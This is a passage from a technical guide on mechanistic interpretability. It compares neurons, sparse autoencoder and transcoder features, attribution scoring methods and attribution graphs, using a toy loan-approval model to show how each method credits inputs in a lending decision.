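The strongest evidence for using neurons comes from Arora and colleagues, who tested them on subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, which has about 459,000 MLP neurons. Each item paired two sentence openings that differed only in whether the subject was singular or plural, such as "The parents" and "The parent". Some of the four sentence types put another noun between the subject and the verb, as in "The secretaries near the cars". They measured how much higher the model scored the correct verb form than the other form. They chose units using 300 pairs and tested the resulting circuit on 40 others.

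They used two scores. With m for the average margin,

circuit faithfulness score = (m with only the circuit intact − m with everything ablated) / (m of the full model − m with everything ablated)

The circuit completeness score has the same form, but its first term is the margin with the circuit ablated and everything else intact. A perfect circuit scores 1 for faithfulness and 0 for completeness.

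The toy approver shows why both scores are necessary. The approved applicant has s = 2 and d = 2, and ablating a feature replaces its value with the comparison applicant's. The margin is +1 with nothing ablated and −3 with everything ablated. A circuit containing only s keeps the margin at +1, so its faithfulness score is a perfect 1. But ablating s alone also leaves the margin at +1, because d is still intact, so the completeness score is 1 when it should be 0. The circuit containing both s and d scores 1 on faithfulness and 0 on completeness.

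Earlier comparisons between neurons and dictionaries often used the MLP's output, after the down-projection, as the neuron baseline. Arora and colleagues used the activations before the down-projection, and their circuits were about 100 times smaller. They suggest that the nonlinear function encourages features to align with individual neurons because it acts on each activation separately, and that nothing encourages this alignment after the down-projection.

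Circuits of SAE features were still slightly smaller than circuits of neurons under the usual scoring method, integrated gradients. That gap closed when the researchers switched to RelP, a gradient method that needs only one backward pass. With RelP, about 200 neurons gave near-perfect faithfulness and completeness. Neurons also did well when the researchers selected them without the paired sentences, which is useful for loan files, where good pairs are hard to construct.

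This challenges one of the main reasons for training dictionaries. If neurons give circuits of the same size and quality, the analyst can skip training a dictionary and avoid its reconstruction error. But agreement is a simple choice between two words that depends on one known property. A circuit for a loan decision that depends on income, debts and employment history could be much larger. The two scores also measure only whether the circuit controls the margin, so a high-scoring circuit may still be hard to understand.

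Arora and colleagues' second experiment illustrates the work involved. They asked Llama 3.1 8B Instruct for the capital of the state containing Dallas and found 257 neurons with high scores. They picked 23 with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, including "Texas" and "say a capital". Multiplying a group's activations by a chosen factor between −4 and 4 changed the top answer for every group except "state". Suppressing the "Texas" group, for instance, made the model name capitals of other states. Factors that large can push activations outside their natural range, so this mostly shows that the groups can control the answer, not that the model normally uses them to produce it. Even so, the groups matched those Lindsey and colleagues found with cross-layer transcoders in a different model.

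### What a dictionary adds to the neurons

Shabalin and Piotrowski help explain why the two approaches can agree. They compared the features of 13 open transcoders with the neurons of the underlying models and found that many features were near copies of a single neuron, with closely matching encoder and decoder directions. These "neuron features" made up a small part of most dictionaries but more than half of all feature activations in late layers. In a study of addition in Llama 3.1 8B, removing their contributions cut accuracy from 94.3% to 30.6%.

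Dictionary features detect narrow concepts better than neurons do. The researchers took 1,500 two-word phrases, found the dictionary feature and the neuron that best detected each, and checked the text on which each unit was most active. The dictionary feature was responding to the right phrase 75.6% of the time, while the neuron almost never was. A phrase such as "payday loan" might therefore have its own dictionary feature but no neuron. Dictionary features can also have clearer meanings than the neurons they combine. When Gemma 3 4B translated the Russian word for "red", three neurons with several meanings were active, while transcoder features combined two to four neurons into something closer to "red" alone. Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure how far the original model represents such combined features.

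Neurons were about as easy to interpret as transcoder features at their highest activations, but clearly harder across their full activation range. For a loan decision, it makes sense to start with neurons, because they require no extra training or approximation. Adding a dictionary helps when the important neurons have no clear meaning or the question concerns a specific phrase. It also helps in early layers, where few transcoder features correspond to neurons.

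### Retraining the dictionary changes the features

Training an SAE from a different random starting point, or seed, can produce a different dictionary. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs with different seeds on the same layer of Pythia 160M, using the same data in the same order. They paired the features of the two SAEs to maximize average cosine similarity, once by encoder and once by decoder. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each. Only 42% of features were shared. For a larger dictionary trained on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%.

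Training more dictionaries did not solve the problem. With nine seeds, about 35% of the features in a given dictionary appeared in none of the others. Some of these had good labels. One responded to abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, but its nearest match in the other dictionary responded to word fragments. An analyst using that other dictionary could not have included the citation feature in a trace.

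Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found more encouraging results in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, and on average a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. Their dictionaries were smaller, which tends to increase overlap, and they compared only decoder directions. Most features reappeared either in nearly every run or in almost none. Removing the stable features damaged reconstruction and next-word prediction far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The unstable features also spanned much the same region of the model's activation space from run to run, though each run divided it differently.

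As a precaution, the analyst can train several dictionaries and report whether each important feature reappears. If a feature does not reappear, the analyst can test the whole region it belongs to. Discarding unstable features altogether would be a mistake, because a feature that hardly affects prediction on average could still decide a particular application. Many of the unstable features in GPT-2 responded to pieces of words, and a cue in an applicant's name may be a piece of a word.

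Larger dictionaries do not remove the instability either. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders on one layer of Gemma 3 4B. When each transcoder had a million features, only about 22,000 of them had a close match in the other run, and nearly half of those were neuron features.

### Split and absorbed features

A dictionary may also divide the model's activity at the wrong level of detail. In feature splitting, several narrow features replace one general feature. This is probably why Ameisen and colleagues found no single "say 'during'" feature across their twelve prompts. Their features also became more specific as the dictionary grew. In feature absorption, a narrow feature takes over some of the cases that a general one should cover, which can leave gaps in the general feature. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a feature for "U.S. cities except for New York and Los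 Angeles".

When a feature splits, similar applicants can have different features in their traces. Suppose a dictionary splits the toy approver's s into one feature for good credit with a long history and another for good credit with a short history. Each applicant's trace is still correct, but removing only the first feature from every file would miss the effect of credit on everyone with a short history. Absorption is harder to spot. If a "paid off a mortgage" feature absorbed good credit for homeowners, their traces would contain no credit feature, and a reader could wrongly conclude that credit had no effect.

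Ameisen and colleagues handle splitting by grouping related features by hand, which is slow and depends on judgement. To detect absorption, the analyst can check whether a feature is inactive on files where its label clearly applies. Both problems may vary with the type of dictionary. Shabalin and Piotrowski did not see splitting or absorption in their transcoders under ordinary training. Paulo and Belrose found no sign of absorption in their transcoders, though they warn that the test may not suit dictionaries trained on MLPs.

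### Labels that are broader than the feature

Language models now write most feature labels. As *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) explains, a model reads passages on which a feature is active and writes a description. It then uses the description to predict the feature's activation on other passages. The label's score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations. The paper cites advice to treat these labels only as hypotheses.

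*SAEExplainer* (2026) gives two examples of incorrect feature labels. Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of features, described one feature as responding to web development instructions, but texts written to fit that description did not activate it. It responded to code in the Dart programming language. Another feature was labelled as responding to third-person singular verbs, but its trigger was the word "Hates" in film titles. *DECODE* adds that there is no correct answer to check a label against, and that different labelling models often contradict one another about the same feature. *SAGE* (2025) notes that labels written in a single pass often fail to capture features that respond to several distinct patterns.

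People make similar mistakes. Dunefsky and colleagues examined a feature in GPT-2 whose strongest tokens were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", and concluded that it generally responds to Polish surnames. But "oglu" is a common ending in Turkish surnames and "chenko" in Ukrainian ones. For most purposes the difference is minor, but an investigation of discrimination by national origin that relied on this label could reach the wrong conclusion about who was affected. Ameisen and colleagues at first mistook a feature for adding numbers ending in 6 and 9 for one for sums ending in 5, even though they could check it on every possible sum.

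An accurate description of when a feature is active may leave out what it does. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) uses the model's weights to work out which output words each feature favours. In two Gemma 2 models, about a quarter of features favoured a coherent set of words, such as variants of "trust", though the exact share depends on the thresholds chosen. In 88% to 100% of pairs, removing such a feature changed the logit of its main word more than removing a matched feature without a coherent set did. Other features may affect where the next layer attends without favouring any particular word, and a label like "mentions of employment" would not describe that role.

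Before relying on a feature's label, an analyst can write new loan files that fit the label, along with near misses, and see which ones activate the feature. For a name feature, the near misses should include names from neighbouring groups and the same names used for streets or employers. The analyst can then remove the feature to test its effect on the margin, which cannot be inferred from the label.

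### Models built to be traced

Another option is to train a model whose units are easier to read from the start. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small models on Python code while forcing most of their weights to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero, so each neuron had few connections. The circuits for 20 simple tasks were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same overall prediction loss.

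One circuit chooses the quotation mark that closes a string. An early neuron detects that a quotation mark is present, and another detects whether it is single or double. An attention head then uses the first neuron's output to find the mark and copies the second's output to the end. The whole circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections. Another circuit measures how deeply lists are nested by averaging over the preceding text. From this, the researchers correctly predicted that very long lists would confuse the model, and such lists also confused ordinary models of similar ability. A correct prediction about new inputs is better evidence than a plausible diagram. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) finds readable roles for many single weights in weight-sparse models, far more than in ordinary ones.

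Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of comparable ability, and Gao and colleagues do not expect them to reach the level of the most capable systems. The researchers also trained a sparse model alongside an existing ordinary one, with learned maps between the two. Changing a quotation-mark feature in the sparse model then changed the ordinary model's choice as expected, but they tested only two simple tasks and call the results preliminary.

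In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) report a much smaller penalty with a different design. Their company, Guide Labs, trained Steerling-8B, a diffusion language model with 8 billion parameters. The team built a library of more than 33,000 concepts and used it to label over a trillion tokens of training text. Just before the output, a concept module expresses the model's internal state as a sum that includes contributions from named concepts. Because the last step is a sum, each logit splits exactly into its parts, and so would a decision margin.

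Steerling-8B scored within about 10% of the benchmark average of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. Both the shorter training and the concept module contributed to the gap. In separate experiments with models of different sizes, adding the module reduced performance slightly, and the reduction was no greater in larger models.

The exact split would be an advantage in tracing a loan decision, but it leaves two gaps. Some of the output passes through parts of the module that have no human label, and a cue from the applicant's name could end up there if the concept library doesn't include it. The split also starts from concepts that an ordinary transformer has already computed, so if "high risk" accounted for most of a denial, the analyst would still have to trace how the model got from the applicant's file to "high risk".

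## Scoring how much each unit contributed

Once the analyst has a margin, a comparison case and a set of units, they give each unit an attribution score. Most scoring methods use two runs of the model, one on the application being explained and one on the comparison case. Below, hᵢ is unit i's value in the first run and hᵢ′ is its value in the second.

In the toy approver, the approved applicant has s = 2 and d = 2, the comparison applicant has s = 0 and d = 0, and the natural contrast is 4. The name feature n is 0.5 in both runs, and every method below scores it 0, so the examples leave it out.

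### Changing one unit at a time

The most direct method is to replace a unit's value, rerun the model and see how far the margin falls:

ablation score of i = M(explained run) − M(explained run with hᵢ replaced)

The replacement can be zero, an average over many files, or the comparison value hᵢ′. Setting either s or d alone to 0 leaves the approved applicant's margin at +1, so each scores 0. Setting both to 0 lowers the margin to −3, so their joint score is 4, which can't be predicted from their individual scores.

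Replacing both features with their averages hides even this joint effect, because the average applicant also reaches the cap.

Interchange also works in the other direction, by copying the approved applicant's value into the comparison run:

interchange score of i = M(comparison run with hᵢ′ replaced by hᵢ) − M(comparison run)

Copying in s = 2 raises the margin from −3 to +1, so s scores 4. Feature d also scores 4. The two scores add up to 8, twice the contrast, because each feature gets full credit for a gain that either one could produce alone.

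Each score takes one forward pass, meaning one run of the model from input to output. Llama 3.1 8B has 1,024 attention heads and 32 MLP blocks, so scoring all of them on one loan file takes about a thousand runs. Scoring its MLP neurons at a single token position takes about 459,000 runs, one per neuron. Testing every pair of those neurons, to catch cases like s and d, would take about 105 billion runs.

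### Gradient times change

A gradient measures how fast the margin changes when a unit changes slightly. One backward pass, which works back through the network from the margin and costs about as much as two forward passes, gives the gradient for every unit at once. Multiplying it by the difference between the two runs gives a score:

gradient score of i = (hᵢ − hᵢ′) × ∂M/∂hᵢ

Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) note in *Matryoshka Attribution* that interpretability researchers rediscovered this method and renamed it attribution patching. The paper has the same first author as the neuron study in the previous section.

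The score treats the slope as constant over the whole change. At the approved applicant's values, s + d is 4, which is above the cap of 2, so a small change in either feature has no effect and both gradients and both scores are 0. At the comparison applicant's values, s + d is 0, and each extra point of s adds 2 to the margin. Multiplying this gradient of 2 by the change of 2 in s gives a score of 4. Feature d also scores 4, and the total is 8 because the method extends the slope past the cap.

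These scores happen to match the one-at-a-time edits, but gradients often miss the effect of a full removal. An applicant with s = 2 and d = 1 is also above the cap, so the gradient for s is 0, but setting s to 0 lowers her margin from +1 to −1.

A second backward pass lets the analyst compute the gradient at both ends. If a unit scores 0 at one end and 4 at the other, its effect has saturated somewhere in between, and neither score should go into a report without further checks.

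### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients uses the average slope over a straight path from the comparison case to the explained case:

integrated gradient of i = (hᵢ − hᵢ′) × (average of ∂M/∂hᵢ along the path)

At a fraction t of the way from the comparison applicant to the approved one, s and d both equal 2t, so s + d = 4t. The gradient is 2 in the first half of the path, where the sum is below the cap, and 0 in the second half. The average gradient is 1 and each feature changes by 2, so each scores 2. The scores add up to 4, the same as the natural contrast. This property is called completeness, and integrated gradients has it whenever the average is exact.

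In practice, software samples a limited number of points and runs one backward pass for each. With five evenly spaced points ending at the approved applicant, only the first two are below the cap. The average gradient is then 0.8, and each feature scores 1.6, for a total of 3.2. Comparing this total with the contrast is an easy way to check whether the path needs more points.

The method was designed for a model's inputs. Arora and colleagues describe three ways to extend it to internal units in their neuron study. Conductance blends the two inputs in steps, runs the model on each blend to get each unit's value, and multiplies each small change in that value by the gradient at that point. IG-inputs uses the same blended inputs but multiplies the average gradient by the unit's total change. IG-activations sets the internal activations directly to intermediate values.

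IG-activations scores depend on which units move together. If s goes from 0 to 2 while d stays at 2, the sum never falls below the cap, so s scores 0, the same as its ablation score. If s and d move together, each scores 2. Reporting only "integrated gradients" therefore leaves out information that could change the result.

### RelP

RelP, short for relevance patching, takes the gradient through a linearised copy of the model:

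RelP score of i = (hᵢ − hᵢ′) × ∂M_lin/∂hᵢ

The copy gives the same output as the original model on the explained file, but it holds constant the attention weights, the factor that rescales the residual stream, and the fraction of its input that each neuron's nonlinear function lets through. Many current models also multiply two computed numbers inside each MLP. Gradient times value would credit each number with the full product, so RelP halves the gradient there.

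RelP has no rule for the toy approver's cap, but the same idea applies. For the approved applicant, the cap lets through 2 of the 4 points in s + d, which is half. Holding that half constant gives

M_lin = 2 × ½ × (s + d) − 3 = s + d − 3

A single backward pass now gives 1 for each gradient and 2 for each score. The linear copy is exact for this applicant, but it wrongly predicts a margin of −1 if her good credit disappears.

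### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a group's winnings among its members. Starting from the comparison case, the analyst switches units one by one to their values in the explained case and records how much each switch adds. The Shapley value of a unit is its average gain over all N! possible orders of N units:

φᵢ = (1/N!) × sum over all orders of (M just after switching i − M just before)

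Whichever of s and d goes first adds 4, and the other adds nothing. Each feature's average contribution over the two orders is 2, and the contributions always sum to the contrast.

An exact calculation needs the margin for every combination of switched and unswitched units, which takes 2^N runs for N units. Three features need 8 runs, twenty need about a million, and the 200 neurons in the verb agreement circuit would need about 10^60. SHAP and similar tools therefore rely on sampling or on shortcuts for particular types of model.

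### Why the answers differ

| Method | s and d each | Total | Computing cost for N units | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ablate one unit | 0 | 0 | N forward passes | What this approval would lose without the unit |
| Copy one unit into the comparison run | 4 | 8 | N forward passes | What the denied applicant would gain from the unit alone |
| Gradient × change, approved applicant | 0 | 0 | 1 backward pass | The effect of a small change near the approval, scaled up |
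| Gradient × change, comparison applicant | 4 | 8 | 1 backward pass | The effect of a small change near the denial, scaled up |
| Integrated gradients | 2 | 4 | 1 backward pass per point | The unit's share of the gap when all units move together |
| RelP | 2 | 4 | 1 backward pass | The unit's share when the model's nonlinear steps stay fixed |
| Shapley values | 2 | 4 | 2^N forward passes | The unit's average gain over all orders of switching |

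All seven calculations are correct. The ablation score shows that the approved applicant would still have received the loan with bad credit. The interchange score shows that good credit alone would have been enough for the denied applicant. The three methods that assign 2 to each feature divide the gap between the applicants, and their scores do not describe the effect of either edit.

The three methods agree here only because s and d are symmetrical and start from zero. If the comparison applicant instead has s = 0 and d = 1, the applicant's margin is −1 and the contrast is 2. Integrated gradients then gives about 1.33 to s and 0.67 to d, because s changes twice as much. Shapley values give 1 to each, because either change alone is enough to reach the cap. RelP gives 2 to s and 1 to d, which add up to 3 rather than 2. Arora and colleagues proved that RelP is complete for a baseline of zero,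 but the total can be wrong for any other baseline.

A theorem by Blair Bilodeau and colleagues, cited by Arora and colleagues, also gives a more general reason not to use complete scores as forecasts. It shows that any method that is both complete and linear, such as integrated gradients or SHAP, can fail to beat random guessing at inferring how a model would respond to changes near the case explained. A method is linear if its scores for a sum of two models are the sums of their separate scores.

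### Testing the scores on groups of units

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark tests how well scores identify the parts of a model that produce a behaviour. Each method ranks the model's attention heads and MLP blocks, or the connections between them. The test keeps the top-ranked parts (the circuit), replaces the rest with their values on a paired input, and calculates the circuit's faithfulness score. It repeats this for ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the model to all of it, and reports the area under the resulting curve. A random ranking gets about 0.25.

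Arora and colleagues compared methods on 12 combinations of task and model. The models were GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5-0.5B, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. The tasks were arithmetic, multiple-choice questions, science questions, and finishing a sentence that mentions two people and repeats one name, where the correct ending is the other name. The table gives each method's average validation score for ranking attention heads and MLP blocks.

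| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Matryoshka attribution | 2.06 |
| AttnLRP | 1.32 |
| Integrated gradients, 10 points | 1.30 |
| Ablation with comparison values, one unit at a time | 1.15 |
| Integrated gradients, 5 points | 0.82 |
| RelP | 0.72 |
| Gradient × change | 0.46 |
| Copying one unit at a time into the comparison run | 0.28 |

Gradient times change did little better than chance. Integrated gradients improved a lot when the number of points rose from five to ten, but thirty points scored 1.29, no better than ten. The choice between conductance and IG-inputs hardly mattered, as they scored 0.83 and 0.82 at five points.

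Real interventions scored below an approximation, even though each one measures the effect of a single unit exactly, because the benchmark keeps and removes units in groups. Ablating one unit at a time misses units that can replace each other, as with s and d. Copying in one unit at a time misses units that only work together, which probably explains why this method scored close to random.

### Learning the scores directly

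Matryoshka attribution, the highest scorer, learns its ranking by training on groups of units. Every unit starts with a score of 0. At each training step, the method picks a random number k and gives unit i a weight

αᵢ = σ(scoreᵢ + c)

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and c is set so that the weights add up to k. Each unit's output then becomes a blend, with a fraction αᵢ of what it would normally compute and the rest from the comparison input. A backward pass adjusts the scores to make the blended model favour the original answer. Because k varies, the scores have to work for small circuits and large ones.

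Training took 500 steps, with one backward pass each, for heads and MLP blocks, and 5,000 steps for connections and individual neurons. When the paper appeared in September 2026, the version for connections led the benchmark's public leaderboard with an average score of 5.6 on a hidden test set, compared with 1.95 for second place.

That lead is less relevant to explaining a decision than it looks. A circuit that matched the full model at every size would score 1. An average of 5.6 means the circuits favoured the right answer far more strongly than the full model did. This can happen when a circuit includes the units that support the answer and omits those that oppose it. A loan trace built this way could leave out most of the evidence against approval. The method also trains on the margin that the benchmark measures.

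The score has no upper limit and large circuits dominate it, so Arora and colleagues add a measure that gives small circuits more weight and counts how often a circuit still prefers the right answer. On that measure, Matryoshka attribution beat integrated gradients for some types of unit and scored slightly lower for others.

The learned scores also give an order of importance, not each unit's share of a decision. Adding 10 to every score would leave the ranking unchanged. In the toy approver, s and d would tie for first, ahead of n, but the scores wouldn't show how many points either was worth. Because the method learns one ranking from a whole set of examples, it suits questions about a lender's policy better than questions about one applicant.

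Combining several methods can also improve a ranking. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), which reports on a competition built around the benchmark, found that this was particularly effective, as was filtering out components whose contributions were unstable.

### Why RelP does well in one test and badly in another

RelP's score of 0.72 is hard to reconcile with the neuron study, where RelP beat integrated gradients in almost every setting while using one backward pass instead of ten. But that study ranked individual neurons and other fine-grained units in one model on a grammar task, while the 0.72 comes from ranking whole attention heads and MLP blocks in four models.

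The neuron study also includes a benchmark run on connections in Llama 3.1 8B. It measured how far the circuit faithfulness score was from 1, averaged over circuit sizes, so lower is better and overshooting counts as an error. Arora and colleagues report 0.08 for RelP, 0.10 for the better version of integrated gradients and 0.08 for plain gradient times change. Plain gradient times change therefore tied for first place here, although it came near the bottom of the table above, which used different units and a different measure.

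RelP's treatment of attention may explain part of its weakness. RelP holds the attention weights constant, so it cannot credit a unit for changing where a head attends. The attribution graph for the World War II question missed the choice of 1945 for the same reason. AttnLRP uses similar rules but lets credit pass through the attention weights, and it scored 1.32. However, restoring ordinary gradients through the attention weights does not reliably improve RelP. On the repeated-name task, this change raised RelP's score from 0.25 to 1.41 in GPT-2 small but lowered it from 1.11 to 0.41 in Llama.

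### SHAP on dictionary features

These benchmark results for heads and MLP blocks may not carry over to dictionary features. In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) tested SHAP on SAE features from layer 7 of GPT-2 Small. They trained a small neural classifier on 116 of the features to tell positive film reviews from negative ones, then scored each feature's contribution to the classifier's output with SHAP, integrated gradients and gradient times change.

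The three methods ranked the features fairly similarly, with correlations between 0.42 and 0.80, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship. The rankings from SHAP and integrated gradients correlated at only 0.28 with how much steering each feature at the last token changed GPT-2's own preference for "wonderful" over "awful". None of the three methods reliably predicted whether a feature would make the model more positive or negative.

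Xie and Al-Moubayed conclude that agreement between methods is no substitute for testing them against interventions. The toy approver supports this, since three methods all give s 2 points, which would mislead someone who wanted to know what happens without s. Xie and Al-Moubayed's experiment is less convincing as a criticism of SHAP, because the SHAP scores explain the classifier while the interventions measure the language model. The two may depend on different features, so SHAP could describe the classifier perfectly and still have a low correlation with the intervention results.

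A second test checked whether features whose activation changed after a sentence was edited got higher scores than randomly chosen ones. The edit either added a clause that expressed an opinion or deleted the one word that did, with 100 pairs of sentences for each type. SHAP ranked the changed feature higher 79% of the time for additions but only 52% for deletions, compared with 50% for guessing.

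The researchers suggest that a deletion spreads small changes over many features. The baseline may also contribute, because they compared each sentence with an average. Most SAE features are inactive most of the time, so a feature that has just switched off has a value close to its average. The result matters for a denial caused by something missing from the file, such as proof of income. A matched file that includes the document is a better comparison than an average, because the missing feature then has a nonzero change to score.

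### When a large contribution makes no difference

Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026), in *Every Component Is a Lookup*, present a method called UNPACK that uses neither gradients nor a comparison case. It starts with each component's direct contribution to the output score and passes that credit backwards from a single forward pass. At each step, it divides the credit I among the parts that produced a component's output:

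credit to part i = I × cᵢ / (sum of all the c's)

Here cᵢ is how far part i pushed the output in the relevant direction. If positive and negative contributions nearly cancel, the sum is close to zero and the credits become huge, so UNPACK sets a minimum size for the denominator. It then divides each part's credit among the earlier components that fed it. In the toy approver, the capped term adds 4 points to the approved applicant's margin and gets half its input from s and half from d, so s and d receive 2 points of credit each.

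UNPACK also calculates an interaction score for how strongly one component drives later attention heads or MLPs. Chen and colleagues tested these scores on Pythia models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They removed a component's output from the input to later heads or MLPs and measured how much worse the model predicted ordinary text. Within a layer, the correlation between the interaction score and this drop in prediction quality ranged from 0.72 to 0.96.

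These correlations are much higher than those in the SHAP experiment, but the test was easier. The researchers chose five components per layer to cover the full range of scores, which makes a strong correlation more likely than if the components had similar scores. The test also measured damage to general text prediction rather than a change in one decision.

Chen and colleagues discuss a weakness in the credit scores. On the repeated-name task in GPT-2 small, first-layer components received high credit whether or not the prompt repeated a name. The researchers compared 100 task prompts with matched prompts in which no name repeats, and counted how often each component appeared among the sources of credit. In layers 2 to 6, components that earlier intervention experiments had linked to the task appeared 30 to 70 percentage points less often when no name repeated. The frequency for first-layer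 components hardly changed. Chen and colleagues suggest that these components act like a constant added to every prompt.

In a loan trace, a unit that recognises the text as a loan application could similarly get high credit in every approval and denial. Removing the unit might break the model's answer, but the unit would not explain why one applicant succeeded and another failed. Methods that multiply by hᵢ − hᵢ′ automatically give such a unit 0 credit when its value is the same in both files. With UNPACK, the analyst has to run a matched file separately and compare the credits. Chen and colleagues could not make this comparison for a second task, which asks the model for a year later than a given one, because there is no matched version with the task removed.

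### Choosing a method

The analyst can usually ablate each unit when there are no more than a few thousand, as with the heads and MLP blocks of Llama 3.1 8B. Also copying each unit into the comparison run doubles the compute and catches units that are sufficient but not necessary. Testing all pairs among the 20 highest-scoring units adds only 190 runs and would reveal the joint effect of s and d.

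With hundreds of thousands of neurons or dictionary features to score, the first pass requires gradients. RelP is a good choice for individual neurons because it takes little compute and performed well on verb agreement. If the decision may depend on where the model attends, AttnLRP or integrated gradients with at least ten points is safer. Gradient times change is best kept for a quick search, run at both ends of the comparison. After any of these, the analyst can ablate the few hundred highest-scoring units individually, with one run for each.

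Exact Shapley values are practical for about ten units or groups, which take 1,024 runs. An analyst could group features into categories such as income, debt, credit history and employment, and report how much of the margin each category contributes. This suits a report that must account for the whole gap between two applicants, provided it also gives the ablation results for readers who want to know what would have changed the decision.

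Matryoshka attribution is worth the training it requires when the analyst is asking about many applications and has paired files to learn from. UNPACK is an option when there is no comparison file, but its highest scores may then go to units that are equally active for every applicant.

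## Building the path from the input to the decision

An attribution score measures how much a "high risk" feature contributed to a denial, but doesn't show whether the feature was responding to the applicant's debts, job or name. To find out, the analyst scores the feature's inputs, then their inputs, and so on back to the words of the application. The result is an attribution graph. Its nodes are tokens, features and outputs, and each edge measures how much one node contributes directly to another. Several current tools follow the procedure of Ameisen and colleagues, which turns a single run of the model into sums that the analyst can split at every step.

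### Making the run add up

The procedure first replaces each MLP's output with a transcoder's reconstruction of it. On its own, this replacement model diverges from the original because the reconstruction error in one layer changes the input to the next.

To correct the drift, the analyst runs the original model on the application and records an error term at every layer and token:

error = true MLP output − reconstructed output

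Adding these terms back as constants makes every activation and logit match the original run exactly. Each term becomes an error node in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues call the corrected version a local replacement model because the constants fit only one input. The analyst has to recompute them for each new applicant.

The exact match follows from the arithmetic, so it isn't evidence that the transcoder is good. A transcoder with meaningless features would match just as well, with the error nodes supplying nearly all of the output.

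Attention weights and the rescaling of the residual stream are still nonlinear, so the analyst freezes both at their values from the original run. The input to each feature is then linear in the earlier activations. Doubling an earlier feature's activation doubles its contribution to that input, but the receiving feature still stays inactive unless its input reaches a threshold.

### Computing the edges

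The edge from a source node s to a target node t is

edge from s to t = aₛ × wₛₜ

where aₛ is the source's activation and wₛₜ is the effective weight between the two. When both nodes are at the same token, part of this weight is the fixed connection strength from the section on transcoders. When they are at different tokens, the weight depends on the attention heads that carry information between them.

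Suppose a "missed payment" feature has an activation of 3 in the middle of a loan file. At the final token, one attention head gives that position a weight of 0.5. The head transforms the feature's output direction, and the result has a dot product of 0.4 with the input direction of a "high risk" feature. The effective weight is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, so the edge between the two features has a strength of 3 × 0.2 = 0.6. If several routes connect the features, the analyst adds up their contributions.

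One backward pass from a target node gives all of its incoming edges, so the number of passes grows with the number of active features. For a long prompt, the analyst can start at the output and expand only the most influential nodes, counting the unexplored ones as errors. Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so a path traced back to an error node stops there.

### Adding up the indirect paths

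Edges show only direct contributions, and a word in the application usually affects the decision through several features. To measure the word's total influence, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of every edge and rescale each node's incoming edges so that they add up to 1. They store the results in a matrix A, with a row for each target and a column for each source.

A small example graph has one token, one error node, two features and a decision. Feature F1 contributes 3 points to the decision and F2 contributes 1, so their shares are 0.75 and 0.25. F1 gets half its input from the token and half from the error node, while F2 gets all its input from the token.

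| Target | From F1 | From F2 | From the token | From the error node |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| F1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| F2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The strength of a path is the product of the shares along it. The token reaches the decision by two paths and the error node by one:

token: 0.75 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 1 = 0.625

error node: 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375

In matrix terms, A contains the one-step paths and A² the two-step paths. A larger graph also has longer ones, and the total influence is

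B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)^(−1) − I

where I is the identity matrix. The formula on the right gives the sum of all paths without listing them. In the example there are no paths longer than two steps, so B = A + A², and its row for the decision contains 0.75 for F1, 0.25 for F2, 0.625 for the token and 0.375 for the error node. The first two numbers add up to 1, and so do the last two. They describe the same influence at different points along the path, so it makes no sense to add all four.

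Taking absolute values removes the difference between support and opposition. Suppose F2 lowers the margin by 1 point instead of raising it. The margin is then 3 − 1 = 2, but the shares in B stay the same. With signs kept, the token adds 1.5 points through F1 and subtracts 1 through F2, a net gain of 0.5. The error node adds the other 1.5, so three quarters of the margin is unexplained even though the error share is only 0.375. The analyst should therefore look at the signed edges as well.

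Like attribution scores, the shares do not predict what would happen if the model lost a feature.

### What a large error share means

An error node marks the layer and token at which the transcoder missed something, but not what it missed. In the example, 0.375 of the influence on the decision has no known origin. It may have come from the same token, from another part of the file, or from both.

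A large error share therefore weakens claims that something had no influence more than claims that it had an influence. A strong path from the applicant's debts to the denial is still a reasonable hypothesis. But even if no path starts at her name, the name may have influenced the decision through the error nodes. Errors that feed the "high risk" feature are also more serious for a loan trace than errors that feed a feature for the format of the answer.

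Ameisen and colleagues use two summary scores. The replacement score is the share of influence that starts at tokens instead of error nodes, which is 0.625 in the example. The graph completeness score is more lenient. It measures how much of each node's direct input comes from tokens and features, then averages over the nodes, giving more weight to those with more influence. The decision and F2 have no direct error input and half of F1's input is error, so the score is

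(1 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 1) / (1 + 0.75 + 0.25) = 0.81

Both scores are ideally 1. The graph completeness score is unrelated to the circuit completeness score, which is ideally 0.

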